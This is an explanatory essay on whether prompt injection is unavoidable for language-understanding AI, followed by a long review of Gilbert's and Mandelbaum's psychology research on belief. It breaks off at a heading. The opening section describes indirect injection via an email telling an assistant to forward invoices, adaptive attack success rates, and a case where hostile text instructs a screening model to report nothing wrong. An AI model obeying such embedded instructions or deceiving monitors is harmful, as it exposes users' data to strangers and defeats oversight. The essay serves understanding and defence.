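# Is susceptibility to embedded instructions an unavoidable cost of general understanding?

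## The question and the argument behind it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. An attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it against the wishes of the people it works for. The software-security foundation OWASP has ranked it the top risk to such software in every edition of its list since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers construct these texts.

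A program that can understand any text can also understand an order that a stranger has slipped into the text, and might follow it. Engineers have closed similar security holes in databases and telephone networks, but whether they can close this one is in dispute. Part of the dispute is about what understanding involves. If understanding an order already brings a reader some way towards following it, then the weakness belongs to understanding itself, and people have it too. According to *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

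### One stream of text

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the sequence and repeats. All the text it reads at once is its context. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's rules, u is the user's message and d is outside material such as web pages, files and emails.

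Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her inbox, and one of the forty emails in it is from a stranger, telling the assistant to forward a folder of invoices to an address outside her company. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools such as a search function or a mail program. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models, describes how this works. The model produces a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, the software appends the tool's output to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. In this case, the model first calls the mail program, and the software adds the forty emails to the context. The model can then continue that text with either a summary or another call to the mail program, this time to forward the invoices.

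The software marks where each piece of text came from. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist the attack. Each message gets a role, such as user or tool, and a library function formats the messages into a single string with delimiters between them. A well-written library also keeps the text of an email within its assigned role. But the delimiters are tokens in the string too, and how reliably the model treats them as boundaries depends on its training. The model uses the same table to convert every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, regardless of who wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) builds a formal impossibility argument on this point: after the embedding step, no fixed feature of the architecture distinguishes trusted from untrusted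 text.

Developers mixed the sources deliberately, because a task such as summarizing an inbox has to depend on what the emails say. Damianakis and Psounis attribute both the power and the vulnerability of language models to one design choice: any sequence of tokens in the context can in principle influence what the model does next.

Older systems could remove this kind of vulnerability by separating commands from data. In the 1960s, callers could make free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a 2,600-hertz tone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. The trick, which Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes, stopped working once the phone system moved the signals to a separate channel. In the database attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form, and careless software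 inserts it into a command of its own. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the visitor's text to the database as a separate value that the database never executes.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the blog post that named prompt injection, wished for the same two slots in a language model. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model just predicts the next token from all the text it receives.

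### Comprehending, accepting, acting

A reader can comprehend, accept or act on the stranger's sentence about the invoices. Comprehending it means forming a representation of what it says, which is that somebody wants a folder sent to a certain address. Accepting it means treating what it says as true, so that it can guide inference and action. An order is neither true nor false, so the assistant would instead accept a claim that comes with the order, roughly that forwarding the invoices is part of its job for this user. Acting on the sentence means calling the mail program and sending the folder.

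AI companies want their models to understand embedded instructions without obeying them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, covers nearly this case. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take their presence into account when it decides what to do for the user. For the inbox, the assistant might note in its summary that an unknown sender has asked for the invoices, which it could not do without understanding the instruction.

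OpenAI likewise gives text in tool outputs and quotations no authority by default, though a user can give it some. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for private data and send it to a stranger. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. The companies are describing what they aim for, and a model trained towards those aims may still follow an embedded instruction.

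### Direct and indirect attacks, and how to count them

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user and puts the overriding instruction in his own message, for instance to talk a shop's chatbot out of the shop's rules. It is indirect when the instruction arrives in outside material, as in the inbox, where the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed that attackers with no access to a system could steer it by planting text that it was likely to retrieve. A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, though the techniques overlap, because it attacks the model's safety training to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse.

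Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model completes the task in the injected instruction. The stranger therefore succeeds if the model sends the folder, but not if it only mentions the request in its summary. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it means little unless we know who was attacking and how many tries they had. The number of tries matters because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, an attacker needs only one success.

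Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public attack competitions worked. If each email had an independent 2% chance of working, a stranger who sent a hundred of them would still succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An adaptive attacker, who changes the text in response to what the model does, can do better than that.

Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different results for the same model. Meta-SecAlign was trained to resist injection, and its makers reported single-digit success rates for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues report a rate above 95% under the strongest adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, which tests agents on realistic tool-using tasks, the attack success rate with 800 attempts allowed per task was 8.8% for their own model and 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign.

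### The argument in five steps

The case for tying the weakness to understanding itself can be set out like this:

1. General understanding requires a reader to represent whatever a text says, instructions included.
2. To represent something is provisionally to accept it.
3. What a reader has accepted can influence action before the reader has checked it.
4. Checking is costly and fallible.
5. Therefore whatever understands can be steered.

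Step 1 is hard to deny. People fill their emails with requests, and a user who wants a summary wants to know about them, so an assistant that couldn't understand instructions would be useless. Filtering out instructions before the assistant reads the text doesn't remove the need for understanding, because the filter would have to recognise an instruction in any wording.

Step 2 comes from psychology. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that understanding a statement includes initially believing it. Their claim is about people and assertions, so the argument has to extend it to machines and instructions.

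The same paper lends some support to step 3. Participants distracted by a second task came to believe false information about a criminal defendant and used it when deciding on a punishment. Machines, though, can reach step 3 without step 2. If any text in the context can influence the assistant's next action, the stranger's sentence can do so whether or not the assistant accepts it.

The argument has two versions, one psychological and one architectural. Refuting Gilbert would not refute the architectural version. But that version is about a way of building machines rather than understanding itself, so it leaves open whether another kind of machine could understand just as much while keeping its sources separate.

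As for step 4, the simplest reliable check on the inbox assistant would be to ask the user before every action, but OpenAI concedes that confirming every step would often be impractical. Having a second model do the check saves the user's time, but that model has to read the same emails. Willison reproduces an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text also contains instructions for the screening program, which then reports that it found nothing wrong.

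People usually check instructions better than this. Schneier on Security's essay on prompt injection describes a drive-through worker whose customer orders a burger and, in the same request, demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because of social instinct, workplace norms and training. But the essay also describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

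The conclusion in step 5 applies only to the reader, not to the system around it. If the mail program blocks attachments to unknown addresses, a stranger who has steered the model still doesn't get the invoices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, defines security so that a prohibited action is not a violation if the surrounding system blocks it in time. The word "can" also leaves open how often the steering works, so the conclusion covers an assistant that forwards the invoices once in a century as well as one that forwards them every morning.

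### Four meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call prompt injection unavoidable may mean that failure is always possible in principle, because for every model there is some text that would get the invoices sent. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text with the highest probability of success. In those terms, the claim is that this probability never falls to zero. David C seems to mean something similar when he writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contains a stronger conjecture, that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model itself to separate instructions from data. The claim that failure is always possible is weak, since it also applies to human secretaries, and companies still let them open the post.

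A more worrying claim is that nobody can make the failure rate small enough for use. The acceptable rate depends on what the assistant can do and who can reach it. An attack success rate of 8.8% after 800 attempts might be tolerable in a program that recommends music, but not in one that holds a company's invoices, since anyone can send an email and 800 emails cost next to nothing. David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which implies that other systems can.

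The claim may instead be that a model can become more robust only by losing some understanding or usefulness. Schneier on Security describes this as a trilemma, in which an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. It therefore suggests a narrow drive-through bot, trained on the language of food orders, that passes everything else to a manager. Chen and colleagues have evidence against the general claim, because their hardened model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

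Their definition of the problem leaves out some cases where one would expect a trade-off. It assumes that the agent already knows which text is untrusted, and it excludes tasks in which the agent should follow instructions it finds in the data, such as "do what the accountant asks in her last email."

Finally, some people mean that every improvement in understanding makes a model more susceptible to embedded instructions. Greshake and colleagues worried in 2023 that better models would give attackers new methods, such as hiding instructions in images that the models could read. One could as easily expect the opposite, since a model that understands more may also be better at recognizing that a stranger should not be asking for invoices.

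Even if all five steps hold, they show only that failure is possible. To show that the failure rate must stay high, the argument would also have to establish that checks often fail against the attackers a reader actually faces. Resisting embedded instructions would necessarily reduce usefulness only if a reader could not check more without understanding or doing less. The weakness would grow with capability only if a reader's readiness to follow what it reads grew faster than its skill at telling whose instructions count.

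## The theory that understanding includes believing

Step 2 of the argument holds that representing something means provisionally accepting it. Spinoza held this view but Descartes did not, and in the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert ran a series of experiments to test which of them was right.

### Descartes, Spinoza and the library

Suppose someone tells you that the post office shuts at noon on Thursdays. On Descartes's account, you first understand the claim without taking a view of it, then examine it and come to believe or disbelieve it. On Spinoza's account, you believe the claim in the act of understanding it, and undo the belief if you later find a reason to think it false. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) points out that this belief may last only an instant.

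Psychologists call the two accounts the Cartesian model and the Spinozan model. In the Cartesian model, acceptance and rejection are two possible results of one assessment, so neither should be harder than the other. In the Spinozan model, understanding a claim includes accepting it, and rejecting it is an extra step that takes time and attention.

Introspection supports Descartes's account, since it feels possible to consider a claim about the post office without believing it. Gilbert and colleagues think Spinoza's account fits perception better. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves before asking whether the dog is really there, and an animal that questioned everything it saw would be unlikely to survive. They suggest that if the ability to understand speech evolved from the ability to perceive, people may also believe what they are told before questioning it. This argument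 makes Spinoza's account worth testing but isn't yet evidence for it.

The models are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, because a person with enough time should reach the same verdict under either one. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the problem with a library of a few million books, only a few of which are fiction. A librarian who wants to recognise fiction at a glance could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, or she could tag only the novels. The second method takes much less work, but a new novel that hasn't been tagged yet looks the same as nonfiction.

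Both librarians will answer correctly about any book they have had time to catalogue. But suppose somebody slips *The War of the Worlds* onto the shelf and keeps them from reading it. The librarian who uses two colours will see the bare spine and say that she doesn't know yet, while the one who tags only fiction will say that the book is factual.

An experimenter can do the same to human readers by interrupting them just after they have understood a statement, while they are still registering whether it is true. If Spinoza was right, the interruption should lead people to remember false statements as true, but it should not harm their memory of true statements, which never needed a tag. If Descartes was right, it should harm memory of both equally. The true statements are a control, because an interruption that simply made people say "true" more often would also improve their scores on those.

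### Nonsense words and a tone

For their first study, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 female students that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, though the words were really nonsense. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds to tell the student whether the sentence was accurate, though on some trials nothing appeared. On a few trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could.

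The researchers used nonsense because they needed to control when assessment began. A student who read that pelicans are mammals could have judged the sentence from her own knowledge before any label appeared. But using nonsense made the sentences unlike most things people read. *Plausibility matters*, a later challenge to Gilbert's account, observes that most real claims have some plausibility even when they are new to us.

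At the end, the students saw the sentences again as questions and chose one of four buttons for each: true, false, no information (for sentences that had come without a label) or never seen. The analysis covers 33 students and leaves out two who missed a tone. The last column of this table shows the answers not counted in the first two.

| Sentence | Correct | Opposite answer | Other answer or none |
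|---|---|---|---|
| True, uninterrupted | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, uninterrupted | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| False, interrupted | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Interruption barely changed accuracy on the true sentences but lowered it by 20 percentage points on the false ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .028). The students also reacted slightly more slowly to the tone after "false" than after "true" (577 milliseconds against 537), as one would expect if "false" took more work to process, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for significance.

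The last column makes the result a little less clear. Interruption reduced correct answers to false sentences by 20 percentage points. Of those, 12 went to "true" and the other 8 went elsewhere, probably mostly to "no information", which is roughly what we would expect from the librarian with two colours. The rise in "true" answers to false sentences, from 21% to 33%, was not quite significant by itself (p = .067). Each student also saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the most important row of the table is based on 66 answers.

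### Forgetting and guessing

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the result. If the tone had made students forget some of the false sentences, they might have guessed that those sentences were true. To check this, Gilbert and colleagues had mixed nine new sentences into the final test. If the tone had caused forgetting, students should have pressed "never seen" more often for interrupted sentences, but they did so 9% of the time, against 8% for the others. Students also didn't tend to guess "true" when they saw an unfamiliar sentence. They mistook 8% of the new sentences for false ones and only 3% for true ones.

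A student might also remember the sentence, forget its label and then guess "true". Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that an unsure student would hesitate, so they looked at how long the answers took. Students took 4.2 seconds on average to answer questions about interrupted sentences and 4.9 seconds for uninterrupted ones. When they wrongly called a false sentence true, they took 3.4 seconds if a tone had interrupted it and 4.0 if not. Students showed no sign of extra hesitation over the interrupted sentences.

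The evidence against forgetting as an explanation is stronger than the evidence against guessing. The unseen sentences show how people guess about unfamiliar words, but people may guess differently when they recognise a word and have forgotten its label. A quick answer also isn't always a confident one, since a student who has given up trying to remember can guess quickly. Later critics have emphasised this point.

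### Smiling faces

People might accept what they read only because most of what they read is true. In that case they should be able to stop accepting it when they expect falsehoods, as they might before listening to a propagandist. Gilbert and colleagues call this a skeptic's set. Someone who adopted it would first mark every statement false, so interrupting her would make her mistake true statements for false ones.

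In the second study, 20 women watched a video of 16 smiling men. The researchers told them that some of the men had been happy and others sad, and that their task was to learn to spot insincere smiles. The word "true" or "false" appeared just before or just after each face. On some trials a high or low tone followed, and the women had to press the matching button. They later saw eight of the faces again and judged whether each man's happiness had been real.

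Viewers correctly identified 60% of the sincere faces without interruption and 65% with it. Interruption lowered the figure for insincere faces from 65% to 35%. These numbers combine trials in which viewers knew in advance that a smile was false with trials in which they found out afterwards. The timing made no detectable difference, and Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't easily choose to start from disbelief.

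This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The analysis covers 18 women, each of whom saw only one interrupted face with an advance warning of insincerity. A study that small could easily miss a real benefit from the warning.

If the viewers always gave an answer, they called about 65% of the interrupted faces sincere whether the label was "true" or "false". They may have coded every face as sincere and failed to correct the false ones, as in Spinoza's account, or they may just as well have forgotten the labels and guessed "sincere" about two times in three. The study had no unseen faces or response times to help decide between these explanations. Two independent judges rated the sincerity of the smiles at an average of 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the viewers had little reason to guess "sincere" from the faces themselves.

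### Reading about glarks

The third study used no interruptions. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that it has white fur. They saw each fact three times. Then the computer showed them true and false sentences about glarks. Sometimes they had to judge whether the sentence was true, and sometimes they only had to read it as fast as possible. A fake eye-tracking device discouraged them from skipping the reading.

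Students read some of the sentences about ten seconds before judging them. If reading "Glarks have brown fur" leaves a representation of it as true, that representation should then compete with what the student knows.

Students judged false sentences correctly 83.1% of the time if they had not seen them earlier in the test, but 75.5% of the time if they had read them quickly. For true sentences, a quick reading raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. So reading a sentence quickly made students more likely to call it true, whether or not it was.

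Psychologists already knew that people tend to believe statements more when they have met them before, but Gilbert and colleagues had evidence that this result came from reading the false sentence without assessing it, not from familiarity. Students who had judged the sentence the first time, instead of just reading it, were equally familiar with it but did better the second time.

The reading times suggest that the students did not judge the sentences they only had to read. They spent 1.3 seconds on each of these and 1.9 seconds on each sentence they had to judge. False sentences took longer than true ones to judge, but no longer to read.

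Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing comprehension alone, since nothing distracted the students while they read, and its effect is the smallest. Even after a quick reading, students rejected three-quarters of the false sentences, relying on facts they had learned only minutes before. Other psychologists later studied how far readers' knowledge can keep them from believing a false claim as they read it.

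### From belief to a prison sentence

A wrong answer in a memory test does little harm. *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert's next paper, written with Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone, tested whether false information would also affect people's decisions.

Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports as the text crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red, and the participants knew what the colours meant. In one report the false statements made the crime seem worse, for example by giving the robber a gun, and in the other they made it seem milder. Digits also crawled across the screen below the text. Half the participants ignored them, while the other half had to press a button whenever they saw a 5. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal.

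*Thinking is Believing*, by the philosopher Mandelbaum (2013), reports the results in whole years. A blog post by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, gives most of them more precisely.

| Participants | False details made the crime worse | False details excused it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the digit 5 | about 11 years | 5.83 years | about 5 years |
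| Ignoring the digits | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1 year |

The one-year difference was not statistically significant, but the five-year difference was. The false details also shifted the distracted participants' opinions in the same direction, changing how likeable and how dangerous they thought the criminals were and how much they expected counselling to help. A further experiment used time pressure instead of the digits and a college student instead of the criminals, and false information again affected how much participants liked the student.

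This is the best evidence in Gilbert's work for step 3 of the argument, that accepted content can guide action. Participants knew which sentences were false and had no reason to use them, but used them anyway. The effect was also large. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) reports that a repeat of the experiment would need only 12 people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

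The experiment is weaker evidence for step 2. Participants chose the prison sentences after they had finished reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether they believed each red statement as they read it or only lost track of its colour. Gilbert and his co-authors also found that distraction made people remember more false statements as true without affecting their memory of the true ones, which resembles the Hopi result. But as Pantazi and colleagues note, participants did the digit search only while reading the false statements. It was therefore unlikely to affect their memory of the true ones.

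In their version of the experiment, Pantazi and colleagues distracted some people during both true and false statements, and found that false details swayed the judgements of undistracted people just as much. This suggests that readers are more credulous than Gilbert supposed, but it casts doubt on his explanation for their credulity.

### Mandelbaum's stronger thesis

Gilbert had set out his general account in a 1991 article, *How Mental Systems Believe*. According to Mandelbaum, Gilbert took no firm position there on whether people have to accept what they understand or only do so as a rule of thumb. Mandelbaum argues that they have to. In his view, people believe every thought they have that can be true or false, whether it came from a book, the senses or their own imagination. He thinks they can reject the thought afterwards, with effort, but the structure of the human mind prevents them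 from first considering it neutrally.

Mandelbaum defines a belief as a state that can serve as a premise in reasoning and can combine with desires to cause behaviour. Such beliefs come in degrees. He holds that having a thought raises one's confidence in it at least enough that it could affect what one does, though he leaves the exact level to experiment. He uses the crime-report study to argue that these states are beliefs, since the false details evidently influenced participants' reasoning about what sentence to give.

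The obvious objection is that anyone can think "dogs are made of paper" without believing it. Mandelbaum replies that people can't observe their own beliefs and instead infer them from their considered judgements, which they can observe. He imagines a thin man, Fred, who thinks he has a beer belly until his friends convince him that he doesn't. Fred now sincerely denies having one, but every day he looks down and seems to see it, and he still buys baggy shirts and hesitates over fried chicken. On Mandelbaum's view, Fred believes both that he has a beer belly and that he doesn't, but he can report only the belief he endorses. The same is true of someone who thinks "dogs are made of paper", except that this belief is so weak, and the opposite belief so strong, that it doesn't show in the person's behaviour.

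Mandelbaum uses experiments with advance warnings to argue that acceptance is more than a rule of thumb. They build on a well-known study in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes in 25 pairs. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 right and others only 7, then revealed that the scores were made up. The participants still rated their ability in line with those scores. In a later version, experimenters gave the warning before the task began, and it made no difference. Mandelbaum argues that people can usually set a rule of thumb aside when they learn that it doesn't apply, so these participants must have been doing something they couldn't help.

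That doesn't quite follow. Someone who keeps hearing that she is right may start to notice reasons she would be good at the task, such as an ear for insincere writing. A warning about the scores gives her no grounds to discard those reasons.

Mandelbaum also draws on personality questionnaires. Some people tend to answer yes regardless of the question, and they answer faster than people who tend to say no. Participants also said yes more often when they had to pick out the piano notes in background music while filling in a questionnaire. Both findings make sense if "yes" is the answer people have before making any mental effort.

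Much of his case rests on the many other things the thesis would explain, which he sets out in his dissertation, *The Architecture of Belief* (2010). One is anchoring, in which people who have considered a number make later estimates too close to it, even when they came up with the number themselves and know it to be wrong. If they briefly believed the number, they would have to adjust away from it. Another is the habit of testing an idea by looking for evidence in its favour, which would be sensible for someone who already believed the idea. The thesis would also explain why negative sentences are harder to process than positive ones, since a reader would have to form and accept the positive claim before rejecting it. It might even explain why people can be frightened by a monster they know to be fictional.

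The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. "They thought it, so they believed it" fits almost any case in which an idea affects someone who doesn't endorse it, and many of these effects have other explanations. They support the thesis only where it predicts something that rival explanations don't.

### What would count against it

Mandelbaum does name some findings that would count against his theory. If the mind accepts and rejects claims by different means, brain damage might destroy the ability to reject them while leaving acceptance intact. But his theory predicts that no patient will understand what people tell him and be unable to believe it. He cites work on patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, who seem to have trouble rejecting claims.

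Experiments on healthy people could also count against the thesis. The thesis predicts that distraction should interfere with rejecting a claim but never with accepting one, so a task that made people equally bad at both would be evidence for Descartes. An interruption that left people undecided about a statement they had clearly understood would be too. Gilbert and colleagues add another test, which they attempted with the smiling faces. If people who expect lies can start from disbelief, so that interruption makes them mistake truths for falsehoods, they say the claim that people must begin by believing is "plainly wrong".

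A person's sincere report that she never believed something would not count against the theory, because Mandelbaum denies that she is in a position to know. Her behaviour also would not show whether she believed that dogs are made of paper, since he expects that belief to have no visible effect. But he predicts that someone who has just considered a less absurd thought, that all dogs carry deadly viruses, will probably sweat slightly on meeting a dog. He reports no experiment that tested this, and a person who had only pictured a diseased dog might sweat as well.

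## Whether the experiments show belief or guessing

When an interrupted student in Gilbert's first study called a false sentence true, she may have believed it while reading it, as Spinoza's account implies, or she may have not remembered its label and guessed.

Belief and guessing lead participants to press the same button. The psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder have used a statistical model to estimate how much of the result comes from memory and how much from guessing. Most experiments that account for guessing have found evidence against Gilbert's view.

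### What goes into a correct answer

Nadarevic and Bell (2024) point out in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* that a count of correct answers mixes memory for the statement, memory for its label and several kinds of guess. Nadarevic and her co-authors use a multinomial processing tree to separate them. This model treats each answer as the end of a path through a few hidden steps, each with a probability.

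Suppose the student studied a sentence with the label "true" and now meets it again. Five probabilities describe what she does:

- D is the probability that she recognises the sentence.
- d is the probability that, having recognised it, she also remembers its label.
- a is the probability that she guesses "true" if she recognises the sentence but has forgotten the label.
- b is the probability that, if she doesn't recognise the sentence, she guesses that she has seen it before.
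- g is the probability that she then guesses "true".

She can arrive at "true" by remembering the label, by recognising the sentence and guessing the label, or by guessing both. Adding up the three paths gives

P("true") = D × d + D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g

For a sentence with the label "false", the first term drops out, because a student who remembered the label would answer "false". D and d can differ between true and false sentences, but the guessing probabilities must be the same for both, because a student who has forgotten a label can't use it to decide how to guess.

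Sentences that appear only in the test help the researchers estimate how students guess. A student who calls one of these sentences old and true must have guessed both answers. The researchers then look for the probabilities that make all the students' answers together most likely.

Gilbert checked for one kind of forgetting. Interrupted students were hardly more likely to press "never seen", so they had probably not lost the sentences themselves. But that check only concerns D, and d can fall without any change in D.

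To see how much this could matter, imagine that people recognise every statement and can answer only "true" or "false". They remember 40% of the "true" labels and 40% of the "false" labels, and distraction cuts both figures to 10%. When they forget a label, they guess "true" 75% of the time.

| Statement | Remember the label | Forget it but guess right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no distraction | 40% | 60% × 75% = 45% | 85% |
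| True, distraction | 10% | 90% × 75% = 67.5% | 77.5% |
| False, no distraction | 40% | 60% × 25% = 15% | 55% |
| False, distraction | 10% | 90% × 25% = 22.5% | 32.5% |

Distraction has reduced memory for the labels "true" and "false" equally, by 30 percentage points. People who forget a label guess "true" 75% of the time, so they guess wrong on 25% of the true statements whose label they forget and 75% of the false ones. Accuracy therefore falls by 7.5 points on true statements (30 × 25%) and by 22.5 points on false ones (30 × 75%).

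If distraction also made people slightly more likely to guess "true", say 83% of the time instead of 75%, accuracy on the true statements wouldn't fall, and accuracy on the false ones would fall by 30 points. Gilbert took this pattern as evidence for Spinoza's view, but in this example it could appear even if nobody believed a false statement while reading it.

Similar arithmetic fits the results of his experiment with smiling faces. Interrupted viewers called sincere and insincere faces sincere equally often, as they would if d had fallen to zero. This doesn't prove they had forgotten every label, because two accuracy rates can't determine three unknowns (memory for "true", memory for "false" and the guessing rate). The later experiments therefore added new statements and further answers.

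### Distraction with the guesses taken out

In *Spinoza's error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) had people study trivia statements from three sources. One source gave only true statements, one gave only false ones, and one gave an equal mix. Some participants learned in advance how reliable each source was, while a control group saw only the sources' names.

If people mark only false statements, the advance information should help them remember which statements came from the source that was always wrong, but not which came from the source that was always right. The information helped with both, and the informed group remembered truth and falsity equally well. It did not help with the half-reliable source. So people seem to store the fact that a statement is true, which they would not need to do under Gilbert's account. But nobody in this experiment was distracted, and distraction was central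 to Gilbert's argument.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder added it in 2019. In the first of two experiments, 65 students imagined that they were preparing for a quiz show. They saw obscure trivia statements, such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain", for three seconds each, followed by the word "true", "false" or "uncertain" for another three. In one group, a picture of a woman or a boy appeared three quarters of a second after the label. The students had to imagine that this was their mother or little brother interrupting them, and press the matching key. After twenty minutes of Sudoku, they took a memory test.

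The second experiment, with 86 students, used all 28 of Gilbert's Hopi sentences and some similar ones, translated into German. The interruptions were now phone calls. This table gives the share of correct labels among statements that students recognised as old, then the model's estimate of d.

| Statement | Correct: uninterrupted | Correct: interrupted | d: uninterrupted | d: interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
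| Trivia, "true" | 85% | 77% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Trivia, "false" | 89% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Hopi, "true" | 54% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Hopi, "false" | 46% | 36% | 0.23 | 0.19 |

When the statements were trivia, interruption damaged memory for both labels, whether or not the analysis corrected for guessing. Descartes's account predicts this result, but Spinoza's doesn't.

The results for the Hopi sentences are more surprising. In the raw answers, interruption reduced accuracy for false sentences but not for true ones, as Gilbert found. But in the estimates of d, the only significant fall was in memory for the label "true". When interrupted students had forgotten a label, they guessed "true" more often than uninterrupted students did (38% against 30%) and "false" less often (26% against 33%).

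Putting these estimates back into the formula shows where Gilbert's effect came from. For a false sentence that a student recognises, the chance of a correct answer falls by about 8 percentage points, roughly a third from worse memory and two thirds from the change in guessing. For the true sentences, the extra guesses of "true" helped hide a loss of memory.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder think that people store whichever label is useful. Someone studying a language learns a word when told that a monishna is a star, but learns almost nothing when told that it isn't. A quiz contestant can use both kinds of fact, because knowing that an answer is wrong helps to eliminate it. The psychologist Lisa Fazio discusses both experiments in the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* and concludes that probably neither philosopher was right.

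In the Hopi experiment, students remembered few of the "false" labels even without an interruption, so there was little memory for an interruption to impair. The experiment therefore doesn't show that memory for "false" labels withstands distraction. It does show that distraction can impair memory for "true" labels, which shouldn't exist under Gilbert's scheme. The model's fit to the data was also barely acceptable in both experiments (p = .057 and p = .079, where a value below .05 would have counted as a misfit).

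A defender of Spinoza could object that the model counts some beliefs as guesses. If people treat every unmarked memory as true, then someone who has lost the "false" label for a statement will answer "true" because she believes it. The rise in "true" guesses under distraction would then be the effect that Gilbert described.

The guessing rates make it hard to accept that people treat every unmarked memory as true. If they did, they would answer "true" nearly every time they forgot a label. In the trivia experiment, participants who had forgotten a label answered "true" 13% of the time without interruptions and 23% with them. Their most common guess was "uncertain". That guess is sensible for someone who remembers the other two labels well, because she can infer that she would have remembered a "true" or a "false". Interruptions make this inference less reliable, which may be why interrupted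 participants relied on it less.

By the same rates, the 75% in the worked example is too high for these students. Among guesses of "true" or "false" about the Hopi sentences, "true" made up 48% without interruptions and 59% with them. A constant bias towards "true" therefore can't account for the result, and the change in guessing under distraction explains most of it.

### An "unsure" button

*Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) tested the guessing explanation more directly by giving people an alternative to guessing. The experiment was based on Gilbert's experiment with smiling faces. Students watched silent eight-second clips of people describing someone they had supposedly met on holiday. After each clip, the word "truth" or "lie" appeared for three seconds. On eight of the twenty trials, a tone also sounded and the students had to press the space bar. Later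 they saw a still from each clip and tried to recall the label.

Of the students in the analysis, 42 could answer only "truth" or "lie", and the other 39 could also answer "unsure". If interrupted students believe, rather than guess, that a speaker was honest, the extra option should make no difference, since they aren't unsure.

The students without the button behaved as Gilbert would expect. They called 47% of the speakers truthful when nothing interrupted them and 56% when a tone did. For the students with the button, the figures were 48% and 51%, which did not differ significantly. The contrast between the two groups was significant (p = .019).

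These percentages leave out the "unsure" answers, which made up only a tenth of the total but are enough to explain the result. If all of them would otherwise have been "truth", removing them would lower 56% to 51%. Street and Kingstone report that the extra button did reduce the share of "truth" answers but not the share of "lie" answers.

An earlier study by Street and Richardson found the same thing without a second task. Their participants had to give an answer from the first moment of a clip and update it as they watched. They leaned towards "truth" early on, but not when they could say they were unsure.

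Street and Kingstone conclude that people can understand a claim and remain undecided. If they then have to answer, they rely on what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is usually the best guess. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to favor "false".

### When most of the claims are false

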